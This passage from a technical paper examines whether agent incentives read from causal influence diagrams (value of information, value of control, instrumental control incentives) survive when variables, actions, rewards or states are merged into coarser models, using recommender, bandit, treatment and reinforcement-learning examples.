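The coarse graph permits these incentives, but a coarse model with that graph can still lack them. Suppose the merged variable is the pair (B, A), so that merging loses no detail. The program's best choice is the mild post, which earns 0.7. If it had chosen a polarising post, the pair would have been (B, 1). Replacing the actual pair with (B, 1) changes neither M, which copies the first entry, nor the reward. The model therefore has no control incentive on the pair or on M.

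Anand and colleagues prove a general result that supports this example. For any structural causal model, there is another model whose variables are the clusters and whose graph is the cluster graph, and it gives the same probabilities for every counterfactual about whole clusters. Merging variables in this way therefore adds no control incentive to the model itself.

The result is different if the modeller keeps only the user's current opinion, A, and drops B and M. To match the average reward after each post, the modeller can use these rules:

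- after a mild post, the reward is 1 if A = 0 and 0 if A = 1;
- after a polarising post, A is always 1 and the average reward is 0.3.

These rules correctly predict the results of both posts. But if the program shows the mild post and someone sets A to 1, the average reward in this model falls from 0.7 to 0. (1 is the value A takes after a polarising post.) The model now has a control incentive on A, so the redesign seems to have failed. But the arrow A → U is false, because A and the reward are related only through a common cause, B, just as the school's code and the grade are related only through a common cause of their own.

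Merging opinions from before and after the decision also hides a value of information. If the program could observe B, it would always choose the right post and earn 1 instead of 0.7, so VoI(B) = 0.3. In the coarse model, the merged node is downstream of the decision, so its value of information is undefined.

*A Decision-Based View of Causality* (2013) points out that one can still compute a value of information for such variables after some additional assessments, which put the influence diagram into Howard canonical form. This form represents how a variable would respond to each choice separately from the choice itself. In the recommender, one can then compute what the program would gain by learning which opinions the user would have after each post. The opinion after a mild post is the same as B, so learning it is worth 0.3.

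### What merging can add but not remove

The recommender example raises the question of which mistakes a cluster graph can make about incentives. Anand and colleagues prove a theorem about separation that helps to answer it:

- if a set of clusters d-separates two others in the cluster graph, its members d-separate theirs in every fine graph that fits the cluster graph;
- if it does not, then at least one fitting fine graph also lacks the separation.

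A cluster graph can therefore contain open paths that the true fine graph lacks, but any separation in the cluster graph also holds in the fine graph.

A one-way rule for incentives follows from this theorem and the graphical criteria. Suppose that:

- the decision and the utility are not merged with anything;
- the cluster graph has no cycles;
- no cluster combines variables downstream of the decision with variables that are not;
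- the agent observes either every member of a cluster or none of them.

Then if the fine graph admits an incentive on a variable, the cluster graph admits the same kind of incentive on the cluster that contains it. Merging may add incentives, but it can't remove any.

An instrumental control incentive on X requires a directed path in the fine graph from the decision D through X to the utility. Each arrow on this path either lies inside a cluster or becomes an arrow between clusters. The decision and the utility each have their own cluster, so the clustered graph still has a directed path from the decision to the utility through the cluster that contains X.

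Suppose the cluster graph does not admit value of information for a cluster C. Then, if we add an arrow from C to the decision D, D and the other observed clusters d-separate C from the utility. By the theorem, the same variables d-separate all the members of C from the utility in the fine graph. Given these variables, the members together carry no information about the utility, so no single member does either, even if the agent already knows the others. The fine graph therefore doesn't admit value of information for any member of C.

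Value of control and response incentives both depend on directed paths in the minimal reduction, which omits arrows to the decision from observations that are not requisite. By the previous argument, the cluster graph loses the arrow from a cluster to the decision only if the fine graph loses the arrow from every member of that cluster. The cluster graph therefore keeps all the paths that matter for these two incentives.

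Merging can add an incentive, as in the university's grade predictor. If a modeller merges the applicant's gender and high school into a node called "application", the program observes the whole cluster and all four conditions hold. The cluster graph then admits a response incentive on the application. This is correct for the high school, but the graph no longer shows that there is no response incentive on gender.

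Control incentives are safer to read from a cluster graph if the modeller merges only one group of variables and the third condition holds. Then, if the cluster graph admits a control incentive on the cluster, the fine graph admits one on at least one member. This is because some member has a directed path to the utility that doesn't return to the cluster. At least one member is downstream of the decision, so by the third condition all of them are. The member with the path to the utility therefore lies on a directed path from the decision to the utility. The recommender's cluster graph gives a false alarm because A is downstream of the decision and B is not.

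Cluster graphs have a similar one-way property for identification, which means working out the effect of an intervention from records and a causal graph, without an experiment. *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* (2026) reports that, under mild assumptions, any effect identifiable from a cluster graph is also identifiable from the original graph, but an effect identifiable from the original graph may not be identifiable from the cluster graph. In one of Anand and colleagues' examples, two treatments affect two outcomes, and two background variables affect both treatments and outcomes. Merging all three pairs makes the treatments' effect unidentifiable, but leaving either the background variables or the treatments separate keeps it identifiable.

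### Clusters that the agent sees only in part

The fourth condition is easy to overlook because an arrow from a cluster to the decision normally means that the agent observes the cluster. However, the rule for drawing cluster graphs adds this arrow even if the agent observes only one member of the cluster.

Suppose a user's profile contains a language, a, which the program sees, and a favourite topic, b, which it doesn't. The user chose one of two equally likely topics when signing up, and that choice, X, sets b. The program earns 1 for showing a post on the user's topic and 0 otherwise. The language carries no information about the topic, so the program is right half the time. If it could see X, it would always be right, so VoI(X) = 0.5.

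Merging a and b into one "profile" node gives the arrows X → profile → U and profile → D. The profile counts as an observation, so it blocks the only path from X to the utility U, and the cluster graph does not admit value of information for X. This mistake is serious because it is in the opposite direction to the errors in the one-way rule. A designer checking whether the program would use the sign-up choice would wrongly conclude that the program had no reason to use it.

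Leaving out the arrow from the profile to the decision can also hide an incentive. Suppose that V and W are two fair coin flips and the program earns 1 for guessing W. The profile's visible entry shows the program whether V and W match, and the hidden entry is irrelevant. If the program also learned V, it could work out W, so learning V is worth 0.5. In the cluster graph without the arrow, the profile is an unobserved collider that blocks the path between V and W, so the graph hides this value.

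The modeller can avoid both errors by putting the visible and hidden members in separate clusters. This may create a cycle if a visible variable influences a hidden one that influences another visible one, and the modeller must then split the clusters further. Merging a school's quality and its code into one "school" node causes the same problem when the program sees only the code. If funding determines quality and the office misprints one code in five, learning the funding is worth 0.2 to the program, but the graph rules this value out if the merged node counts as observed.

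### When a coarse model must have the cluster graph

Merging variables can't remove an admitted incentive under these conditions. Two earlier coarse models did lose some, but they discarded detail about the values of variables. One kept only the form digit of the school's code, and the other kept only the sum of two cancelling votes. A cluster graph only groups variables and specifies nothing about their values.

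Schooltink and Zennaro (2024), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, work out how these two kinds of coarsening fit together. They start from a type of abstraction, called an α-abstraction, in which the modeller makes three choices:

1. which fine variables to keep;
2. which coarse variable each of them belongs to;
3. how the values of each group translate into values of its coarse variable.

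They require that intervening and then coarsening give the same probabilities as coarsening and then intervening. They compare this with a requirement on graphs alone, that every equality or inequality of probabilities implied by the coarse graph must hold in the fine model for the corresponding groups.

The requirement on probabilities implies the requirement on graphs if the value maps are one-to-one, meaning that no two combinations of fine values map to the same coarse value. Otherwise, a difference in the coarse model still reflects a difference in the fine model, but two coarse probabilities can be equal when the fine ones differ. For example, the form digit doesn't respond to the school's quality, although the full code does.

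Schooltink and Zennaro prove that if the value maps are one-to-one and the modeller keeps every variable, the graph of a consistent coarse model must be the cluster graph. Conversely, every cluster graph has a consistent coarse model of this kind. The one-way rule therefore applies to these coarse models without checking the arrows further. If the value maps merge distinct values, a cluster graph can still describe the coarse model but may have unnecessary arrows.

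Their proofs assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when they are d-separated in the graph. Variables that are copies of each other, like the school's quality, code and grade, violate this assumption. The one-way rule doesn't need faithfulness because it compares only graphs.

Schooltink and Zennaro also extend cluster graphs so that a modeller can drop variables. In their example, smoking and air pollution cause tar deposits in the lungs, which cause both cancer and shortness of breath. Even if nobody can measure the tar, a modeller using an ordinary cluster graph must put it in a cluster with another variable. If the tar is grouped with smoking or pollution, the modeller can no longer intervene on the two causes independently. If it is grouped with cancer or shortness of breath, one outcome appears to cause the other.

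A *partial* cluster graph leaves out the tar deposits. It has an arrow between two remaining clusters if a directed path connects them through dropped variables, so smoking and pollution each have an arrow to both outcomes. A two-headed arrow joins cancer and shortness of breath because the dropped tar influences both. Schooltink and Zennaro prove that every partial cluster graph also has a consistent coarse model. They also show that α-abstraction is equivalent to constructive τ-abstraction if every combination of values of the fine variables occurs in some background state.

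Partial cluster graphs keep directed paths between the remaining variables, so dropping other variables can't hide a control incentive that the original graph admits on a variable that remains. This doesn't hold for value of information. In the coin game, leaving out the lamp hid the value of the second coin.

### A feedback process reduced to its equilibrium

The two opinions in the recommender example are the first two steps of a process that could continue for many days. A modeller may keep only the value at which the process settles, instead of merging every day's opinion into one list.

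Rubenstein and colleagues prove that this can be an exact transformation. They consider processes in which each day's values are a linear function of the previous day's values plus noise:

X(t + 1) = A X(t) + E

X(t) may be a list of several variables, in which case A is a matrix. The noise, E, is random but stays the same from day to day, and A must shrink differences so that the process settles. The coarse model keeps only the limit. The allowed interventions hold one or more variables at chosen values on every day, and in the coarse model they set the corresponding limits to those values.

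The coarse model may contain cycles even though the detailed one has none. Suppose a user's interest in a topic depends on yesterday's share of posts about it, and today's share depends on yesterday's interest. Every arrow runs from one day to the next, so the detailed model has no cycles. At equilibrium, interest and the share depend on each other. Rubenstein and colleagues use this type of example to give cyclic causal models a clear meaning. But an influence diagram can't contain a cycle, so the graphical criteria for incentives don't apply to the equilibrium model.

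A process with one variable avoids this difficulty. Suppose a user's interest in a topic follows

X(t + 1) = 0.5 X(t) + E

with E = 1. Interest settles at 2, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. A provocative post adds 1 to the interest on the day it appears.

| Posts | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One, on day 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.125 | 2 |
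| One every day | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.875 | 4 |

A single post adds 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 to the total interest over all days, but doesn't change the limit. If the program's utility is the total interest above the usual level of 2, its best choice is to show the post, which gives a utility of 2. Replacing the interest on day 0 with its value without the post reduces this utility to 0, and doing the same on day 1 reduces it to 1. The program therefore has a control incentive on the user's interest on every day, and the incentive halves each day.

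The equilibrium model removes this incentive, because the limit is 2 whether or not the program shows the post. Rubenstein and colleagues' list of interventions doesn't include a one-time push, but their transformation would still be exact if one were added. It would map the push to doing nothing, which correctly describes the push's effect on the limit. An exact model of the equilibrium can therefore omit everything that gives the program a reason to provoke the user.

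By contrast, posting every day raises the limit from 2 to 4. If the utility is the user's long-run interest, the program has a control incentive on that interest in both the detailed and equilibrium models.

A modeller may try to keep both the limit and the total, using the total as the utility. After a single post, the limit and the utility are both 2. If someone holds the user's interest at 2 every day, the post has no effect and the utility is 0. In the coarse model, this intervention sets the limit to the value it already has, so it can't change the utility. A coarse model with only the decision, the limit and this utility therefore can't be exact if it allows the program to show the post while someone holds interest at 2. If the modeller allows only interventions on the post, the coarse model can use the rule U = 2D, where D = 1 if the program shows the post and 0 otherwise. The total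 is then correct, but the post's effect is entirely direct, and no variable represents the user's temporary interest.

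## Treatment and advertising choices, where coarser actions or rewards change the best action

Most of the coarse models so far changed only the variables around the agent's decision and utility. A modeller may also simplify the actions or the rewards, for example by treating two drugs as one treatment, or by grading a result "good" or "poor" instead of scoring it. A different action can then be best in the coarse model, even if the model passes a test of exactness, and the incentives may change too.

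### Two bandits at different levels of detail

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, collects a random reward each time, and has to learn the actions' average rewards as it goes. In a causal bandit, each action is an intervention on a structural causal model, and one of the model's variables is the reward. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, by Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, relates two causal bandits that describe the same system at different levels of detail. In one of its examples, the detailed model has three doses of a treatment, an outcome, and a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. The coarse model drops that variable and merges two of the doses.

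The abstraction translates each detailed action and each reward value into a coarse one. Two errors measure how well it does this, and both use the 2-Wasserstein distance between reward distributions. This distance is the square root of the smallest average squared difference over all ways of pairing the two distributions' outcomes.

- The *interventional consistency error*, e, compares two routes to a coarse reward: taking the detailed action and translating its reward, or translating the action and taking it in the coarse model.
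- The *reward discrepancy*, s, compares the rewards of a detailed action before and after translation.

Each error is the largest such distance over all allowed actions. An abstraction with e = 0 is exact with respect to the reward. The averages of two distributions differ by at most the distance between the distributions, so an action's average reward in the coarse model is within e + s of its average in the detailed one.

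### Exact abstractions that change the best action

The earlier bandit example, in which an exact abstraction maps the better action to the worse one, depends on swapping the outcome values, so it fails if the translation must preserve the order of the rewards. Zennaro and colleagues give a second example that does preserve it. The detailed reward is 1, 1.1 or 1.2, and the coarse model records 1.2 as 1 and the other two values as 0.

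| Action | Chance of 1 | Chance of 1.1 | Chance of 1.2 | Detailed average | Coarse average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1.115 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.100 | 0.45 |

The coarse model gives the right probability of a top reward for each action, so e = 0. But the first action is better in the detailed model because its reward is so often 1.1 instead of 1, a difference the coarse model leaves out.

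The best action stays best if the errors are small compared with its lead:

e + s ≤ ½ × (best average reward − next best average reward)

Translation lowers the best action's average by at most e + s and raises any other action's average by at most the same amount, so it can't reverse a lead of 2(e + s). The proof by Zennaro and colleagues derives a strict inequality, but their lemma allows equality, in which case the best action is still among the best but may tie with another. The strict inequality also ensures that the coarse model hasn't merged the best action with a worse one, since both actions' averages would then have to lie within e + s of the same coarse average.

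In the second example, s is about 0.83 and half the lead is 0.0075. However, the best action may stay the same even when the condition isn't met. For example, adding 100 to every reward gives s = 100 but changes no choice.

### Rewards that keep their order

The best action can change even if the coarse model keeps all rewards distinct and in the same order. Suppose action a gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while action b always gives 5. Action a is better because its average reward is 6. If a modeller relabels the reward of 5 as 9, b's average becomes 9 and b is now better.

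This relabelling is one-to-one, so the two models agree in every background state and under every intervention, and the abstraction is constructive. The definitions of abstraction treat reward values as labels, but an average depends on the distances between them.

In an exact abstraction, an action's average coarse reward is the average of its relabelled rewards, so a modeller can check whether a relabelling changes the best action by comparing the actions' averages before and after. Relabelling each reward r as c × r + k, with c above 0, never changes a choice. It multiplies value of information and value of control by c and keeps every control incentive. With only two reward levels, every relabelling that keeps their order has this form. With three or more, any other relabelling that keeps the order reverses some choice between gambles, which is a standard result in expected utility theory.

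Relabelling can also create value of information. Suppose X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Action a pays a prize half the time if X = 1 and never if X = 0. Action b always pays 6. If the prize is 10, a averages only 5 even when X = 1, so the agent always takes b and observing X is worth nothing. If the 10 is relabelled as 20, a averages 10 when X = 1. An agent that sees X then takes a when X = 1 and b when X = 0, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, compared with at most 6 without seeing X.

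| Label for the prize | Best average, X hidden | Best average, X seen | VoI(X) | VoC(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 3 | 7.5 |

The relabelling also creates value of control, because an agent that could set X to 1 would always choose action a. If a modeller instead records a prize of 20 as 10, both the value of information and the value of control disappear.

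Changing the rewards can also create an instrumental control incentive. Suppose an agent chooses between a certain prize of 5 and an even chance of 10 or nothing, and its utility equals the prize. Both choices have an average utility of 5. Replacing the agent's prize with the one the other choice would have brought leaves the average at 5, so there is no control incentive on the prize. If the utility of a prize of 5 rises to 9, the certain prize becomes the only optimal choice, and the same replacement lowers the average utility from 9 to 5. The earlier results on preserved incentives exclude such cases by requiring the utility to stay unchanged.

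### Merging two treatments

Suppose half of all patients are type A and half are type B. Treatment 1 cures only type A, treatment 2 cures only type B, and the utility is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. A doctor who knows each patient's type cures everyone, while one who doesn't cures half the patients with either treatment, so the type has a value of information of 0.5.

The two treatments have the same distribution of rewards, so a coarse model can merge them into a single action, "treat", that cures half the patients. Both errors are 0, and the best average without information is still correct. But the doctor now has only one action, so no information can change what they do, and the value of knowing the patient's type falls to 0.

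A test on the reward alone can't detect this loss. Every patient cured under treatment 1 is type A, and every patient cured under treatment 2 is type B, so once the coarse model includes the patient's type, "treat" can't match both treatments. Zennaro and colleagues measure consistency on the reward alone and assume that the agent receives no information before it acts. That is enough to find the action with the highest average reward, but a test for value of information must include whatever the agent might observe.

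This test is also sufficient if the observations are not downstream of the decision. If two actions give the same joint probabilities for the utility and everything the agent might observe, merging them does not change the value of information, because each detailed policy has the same average utility after translation and each coarse policy has at least one detailed counterpart. The earlier result for exact transformations therefore holds even if the coarse model merges such actions.

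Merging actions with different average rewards can make information look more valuable than it is. If we add a treatment 3 that cures everyone, knowing the type is worth nothing. But a coarse model might merge treatment 3 and no treatment into "other care", with a recorded cure rate of 50%. The best average reward without information is then 0.5, and knowing the type appears to be worth 0.5. Like "raise total cholesterol", "other care" is ambiguous because its effect depends on how someone carries it out.

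A modeller can also remove some actions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) starts from structural causal bandits, in which the agent uses a causal graph to discard unnecessary interventions but keeps at least one optimal action in every model that fits the graph. This preserves the best average reward but not always the value of information. For example, treatment 1 is optimal for a doctor who doesn't know the patient's type, but if treatment 2 is removed, learning the type is worth nothing.

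### Simulations and an email campaign

Zennaro and colleagues tested three ways for an agent in a coarse bandit to reuse what another agent has learned in the detailed one:

- translate the detailed agent's final choice, then always take that action;
- translate and repeat each action the detailed agent took, and collect new rewards;
- translate the estimated average rewards, discard any actions they rule out, and continue learning from there.

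The simulations compared these methods with learning the coarse bandit from scratch using UCB, a standard algorithm that picks the action whose average reward could plausibly be the highest. Each simulation ran 20 times and measured regret, the average reward an agent loses by not taking the best action.

The first two simulations both used exact abstractions. When the abstraction left the labels unchanged, the regret of the transferred choice fell to zero, as it did for UCB. When the abstraction swapped the labels of actions and outcomes, the agent kept taking the worse action, so the regret did not fall to zero.

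Another simulation used an inexact abstraction that translates the better detailed action into the worse coarse one. The agent that copied actions estimated the average rewards correctly but had much higher regret than UCB. Zennaro and colleagues report a consistency error of about 0.229 for this abstraction, which matches the Jensen–Shannon distance in their general definition of the error. Their definition for bandits uses the Wasserstein distance instead, which gives about 0.57. The value 0.229 is too small to use in the bound on average rewards, because translation changes each action's average by 0.32.

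They also compared two ways of merging three doses into two coarse actions, which earn 0.45 and 0.55 on average.

| Dose | Detailed average | Coarse average, first abstraction | Coarse average, second abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Copying the detailed agent's actions led to more regret than UCB under the first abstraction and less under the second. Neither abstraction meets the sufficient condition, but the second maps the best dose to the best coarse action because it merges doses 0 and 2 and leaves dose 1 separate. Few people would choose that grouping to summarize a drug's effects, so an abstraction can help an agent find the best action without describing the system well.

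Transferring the estimated averages led to less regret than UCB when the rewards were 0, 1 and 2 in both models, but more when Zennaro and colleagues changed the coarse model's rewards to 0.4, 0.5 and 10. Under the probabilities they give, the same action is best with either set of rewards, so changing the reward values can slow learning even if it doesn't change the best action.

In a further comparison, an earlier method called B-UCB generally did better than copying actions or transferring averages. It uses the particular causal models to derive tighter bounds on the rewards, and in one of the two tasks these bounds were enough to identify the best action immediately. But B-UCB requires both bandits to have the same variables, so it couldn't be used in the paper's most realistic experiment, on email advertising.

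That experiment starts from a published model of email campaigns based on data from Adobe. The agent chooses a product or a purpose for the emails. These choices influence the body template and the length of the subject line, and the reward depends on clicks.

| | Detailed model | Coarse model |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Photoshop, Acrobat, Stock | Photoshop or Stock; Acrobat |
| Purpose | Operational, promotional, nurture, awareness | Operational or promotional; nurture or awareness |
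| Sending time | Morning, afternoon, evening | Dropped |
| Actions in the experiment | 6 | 4 |

Over 1,000 rounds, transferring the final choice and copying actions both improved on UCB. Zennaro and colleagues explain that the abstraction kept the best action and merged the two actions with the highest average rewards. Transferring the averages did at least as well as UCB, although the bounds were too loose to discard any actions. The experiment was a simulation with a single abstraction, so it doesn't show how often abstractions keep the best action in practice.

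Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, transfer information in the other direction, from a coarse model to a detailed one that takes more compute to simulate. They keep every coarse action whose average reward is within 2(e + s) of the best, and prove that the best detailed action always translates into one of these. In the example where 5 becomes 9, s = 4, so the margin is 8. The coarse averages are 9 and 6, so the agent keeps both actions, which retains the right one but doesn't narrow the choice.

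Dyer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated epidemic in which the agent chooses one community to lock down and tries to minimise infections. The coarse model had fewer, larger communities and longer time steps. With 20 trials in the coarse model and 100 in the detailed one, the method had less regret than UCB as long as the margin was small enough. A narrow margin did little harm here because the best coarse action matched the best detailed one. In general, the guarantee requires a margin based on the true errors, which they acknowledge may be unknown. The guarantee also covers only each action's overall average, so it doesn't limit the error in value of information.

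### Merging states in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied coarser decision problems for much longer. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits early work by Fox and Whitt with the first principles of how merging states affects their estimated values. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent sees a state and takes an action at each step. The state and action together determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on, often with later rewards discounted. A state abstraction merges states into groups.

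A bisimulation merges states without losing any information that matters for the rewards. Under the definition in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), two states may share a group only if every action gives both the same immediate reward and the same probability of moving to each group. For example, *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) describes merging observations of a room that show the same dirty dishes but different wallpaper.

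*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) uses a standard bound on the errors that merging states into groups can cause, both in the optimal values and in the value of any policy that depends only on the groups. For a bisimulation, these errors are zero, so information about which member of a group the agent is in has no value. A bisimulation can't group patient types A and B together, because treatment 1 cures only one of them.

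*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a hierarchy of state abstractions, from bisimulation, the finest, to the coarsest, which groups states by their optimal action. The coarsest kind still lets the agent follow an optimal policy, but planning in the coarse model may not find that policy. Suppose "left" leads to a state worth 10, while "right" pays 1 and leads to a state worth 0. The best action in both of those states is to stop, so the abstraction merges them. If the coarse model weights them equally, the group is worth 5, so "left" appears to be worth 5 and "right" 6. An agent that relies on this model goes right and earns 1 instead of 10. The merge also removes the control incentive on the next state, since both actions now lead to the same group.

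*Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) points out that a policy for merged states always gives a policy for the original ones, but merging reduces the number of policies to search. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) prove that one abstraction can allow a strictly better policy than another only if it separates two states that the other merges. They also show that merging can make an agent's past actions matter. In their example, two first actions lead to different states that the coarse model merges, so the reward for the next action is 0 or 1 depending on which action came first. An ordinary Markov decision process can't represent this dependence, so the modeller has to choose weights and average the two cases.

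Another of their examples, in work that dates from 2021, concerns an agent that learns a policy in one task and uses it in another. They treat states from different tasks as equivalent if every fixed sequence of actions has the same expected outcomes in both. In the first task, every policy is worth 1, so starting with action b is optimal. In the second task, starting with b is inferior to the best policy, which is worth 2. The following numbers fit this description:

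- in both tasks, b pays 1 and ends the task;
- in the first task, taking a and then either action pays 1;
- in the second task, a leads to one of two equally likely states, where a second a pays 2 in one and 0 in the other, and b pays the reverse.

Every fixed sequence of actions has an average reward of 1 in both tasks, so the two starting states count as equivalent. But in the second task, an agent that starts with a and sees which state it has reached can always choose the action that gives a reward of 2. Seeing that state adds 1 to the average reward in the second task and nothing in the first. Vereecken and colleagues prove that policies transfer optimally between tasks in which reacting to the state never beats a fixed plan. In such tasks, information about the states an agent passes through has no value.

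## What would make an incentive verdict independent of granularity

A stricter kind of abstraction does not by itself guarantee that incentives are preserved. Four of the six coarse models in this table are constructive abstractions, and they include cases where incentives are preserved, created and erased.

| What the coarse model changes | Relation to the fine model | Value of information | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive | What decides it |
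|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket machine A becomes machine B | Exact transformation | Undefined | In neither | Created | Agreement about the ticket under the other lever position |
| The school's code keeps only its form digit | Constructive | Erased | In neither | In neither | Whether the code still carries evidence about the grade |
| Three votes become one total | Constructive | Undefined | In neither | Preserved | Whether the verdict concerns all three votes together |
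| Website and leaflet become "publicity" | Constructive | In neither | Created | In neither | Whether each part keeps its own inputs |
| Only the user's current opinion remains | Exact if one can set only the posts | Undefined | Created | Created | Agreement about what happens when someone forces the opinion |
| A prize of 10 becomes a prize of 20 | Constructive | Created | Created | In neither | Whether the utility keeps its scale |

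"In neither" means that both models lack the incentive. "Undefined" means that the variable depends on the decision in at least one model, so the agent can't observe it before deciding. In the second row, the program can't observe the code. In the third, all three voters follow the advertisement. The fifth row uses the recommender with a reward for predicted clicks. In its coarse model, the opinion has a value of control of 0.3, because keeping a user moderate and showing a mild post appears to earn 1 instead of 0.7. In the last row, the incentives concern the variable that determines whether the prize can be won.

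### What each incentive needs

To preserve a verdict about value of information, the coarse model must keep the variable in question, the agent's existing observations, and how both relate to utility under each intervention on the decision. It doesn't have to preserve the effects of intervening on the variable itself.

Value of control does need that, with the decision and the variable forced together, and it also needs the variable's inputs. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) contrasts value of control with the "value of Do", the gain from forcing a variable to one fixed outcome, and describes a case where the value of Do is always 0 but value of control can be positive. The campaign's leaflet is such a case when the printer receives the poll report. A coarse model that drops the report can then be right about every fixed leaflet and still miss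 the value of controlling the leaflet.

A verdict about an instrumental control incentive is independent of granularity only if the models agree on a counterfactual relationship, namely how the value that X would take under one decision relates to the utility that value would produce under another.

We can write these requirements as averages that must be equal in the two models. Let O be the agent's observations and P the inputs of X. Let X(d′) be the value X would have had if the decision had been d′, and let U(d, x) be the utility after forcing D = d and X = x.

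| Incentive on X | Averages that must agree, for all values |
|---|---|
| Value of information | E[U × 1[O = o, X = x] after do(D = d)] |
| Value of control | E[U × 1[O = o, P = p] after do(D = d, X = x)] and E[U × 1[O = o] after do(D = d)] |
| Instrumental control incentive | E[U(d, x) × 1[O = o, X(d′) = x]] |

The first two rows come from the formulas derived for the grade and election examples. The third row splits the nested counterfactual by the value that X would have taken. Setting d′ = d in that row and summing over x gives the ordinary average utility, so the row also determines which policies are optimal.

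### One condition for all three

The strongest joint result that the examples support follows from this table. Suppose that:

- the coarse model keeps D, U, O, X and P unchanged, and P contains every input of X in both models;
- O is not downstream of D in either model, and the noise terms are independent;
- the two models share all the averages in the table.

Then the value of control and the instrumental control incentive on X are the same in both models, in size as well as in presence. The value of information is also the same if X is not downstream of D. This result is derived from the published definitions and covers one decision. A constructive abstraction always preserves the averages if it leaves these five items unchanged and gives each coarse background state the total probability of its fine counterparts. It may merge, blur or drop anything else.

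If any part is dropped, the guarantee fails for some pair of models. Changing the utility's scale creates value of information in the prize example, and merging two treatments removes it. Hiding the school's code removes evidence. The false arrow from code to grade violates the agreement about forced values, the merged publicity variable violates the condition on inputs, and the ticket machines violate the condition on counterfactuals.

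The averages can agree without other features of strict abstractions, such as a map between background states, separate groups for the remaining variables or a translation for every coarse intervention. The utility may also differ between the models by a positive scale factor and an added constant.

No part is necessary for two particular models to agree. If the utility is always 1, no variable has any of the three incentives, and a coarse model that keeps this utility will agree even if everything else in it is wrong.

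### Agreement across a class of models

A verdict is independent of granularity only relative to some class of models. Let Z be a set of variables in a detailed model. A coarse model represents Z if some set of its variables is built from exactly the variables in Z. The verdict on Z is independent of granularity across the class if it is the same in every model in the class that represents Z.

One natural class contains a detailed model and all the coarse models that admissible maps produce from it. If every such map preserves the verdict, two coarse models must give the same verdict even when neither is coarser than the other. For example, one model of a campaign may group voters by age and another by region. Neither can be computed from the other, but both come from the list of individual votes and represent the whole electorate, so they must give the same verdict on whether the campaign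 has a control incentive on the electorate. This requirement doesn't extend to verdicts about "older voters", which only the first model represents.

The definition is trivial if the class contains only one model, and the result becomes more interesting as the class widens. But the class can also be too wide, so both the refinements and the maps need limits.

### Three copies read by majority

We could require a verdict on X to hold for each variable that replaces X in any more detailed model. No control incentive on a binary variable would meet this requirement.

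In a model with X = D and U = X, choosing D = 1 is optimal, and X has an instrumental control incentive. If we replace X with three copies, each equal to D, and set U to their majority value, no single copy has the incentive, because changing one copy leaves the majority unchanged.

The same construction works for any binary X. If X has noise, the modeller first makes the noise a separate node in both models so the copies can share it. Every variable that took X as an input now takes the majority value of the copies instead.

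The original model is a constructive abstraction of the split one. Forcing two copies to the same value translates as forcing X. Forcing one copy, or forcing two to opposite values, leaves either majority possible, so it translates as doing nothing. It also leaves the actual majority unchanged, because the remaining copies still carry the original value. So even the strictest relation in Beckers and Halpern's sequence allows a refinement that removes the incentive from every individual variable. Engineers build this kind of redundancy into safety-critical computers, so it is hard to exclude as unrealistic.

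A verdict about control must therefore be about a set of variables or an event, such as "most of the copies equal 1". The set of all three copies has the incentive in the split model exactly when X has it in the original model. A verdict about the *smallest* set with the incentive would still depend on granularity, because the size of that set depends on the number of copies. Changing the majority takes two copies out of three, but three out of five.

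Value of information behaves differently under this split, because seeing any one copy reveals X. Each copy therefore has the full value of information that X had, as long as the agent sees none of the others. To hide information, a modeller can replace X with a fair coin N and the combination N xor X, neither of which is informative alone, like the two pages of the split form. But intervening on N xor X then changes the value that the two parts encode, although this should translate to no intervention in the coarse model. The coarse model is thus not a constructive abstraction, and the modeller would have to disallow that intervention.

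### Why the maps need limits

Research on the inner workings of neural networks shows what happens when the maps have no limits. The network is the fine model, and the coarse model is an algorithm that might explain how the network solves a task. A concept may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first recode each layer's activations with a reversible function, called an *alignment map*, and then assign parts of the recoded layer to the algorithm's variables.

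Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with arbitrary alignment maps, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of any network that meets these assumptions:

1. the possible inputs are countable;
2. every layer retains all the information in the input;
3. every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
4. the network has enough room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order;
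5. the network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that replace an internal value with one that another input would produce, which are the interventions researchers normally test.

This makes an incentive verdict arbitrary. Suppose a network simulates the ticket machine, taking the lever's position and the hidden coin as inputs and outputting the payment. Machines A and B pay the same amount, 1 + 0.5d, for every input, so they are two algorithms for the same task. If the network meets the assumptions, machine A is an abstraction of it under one alignment map, and machine B is an abstraction of it under another. The ticket has a control incentive in B but not in A.

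Keeping the decision and the utility unchanged doesn't make the verdict independent of granularity. Sutter and colleagues already require the algorithm and the network to share their inputs and outputs, and the theorem still holds, so the freedom to choose what counts as the ticket is enough to change the verdict.

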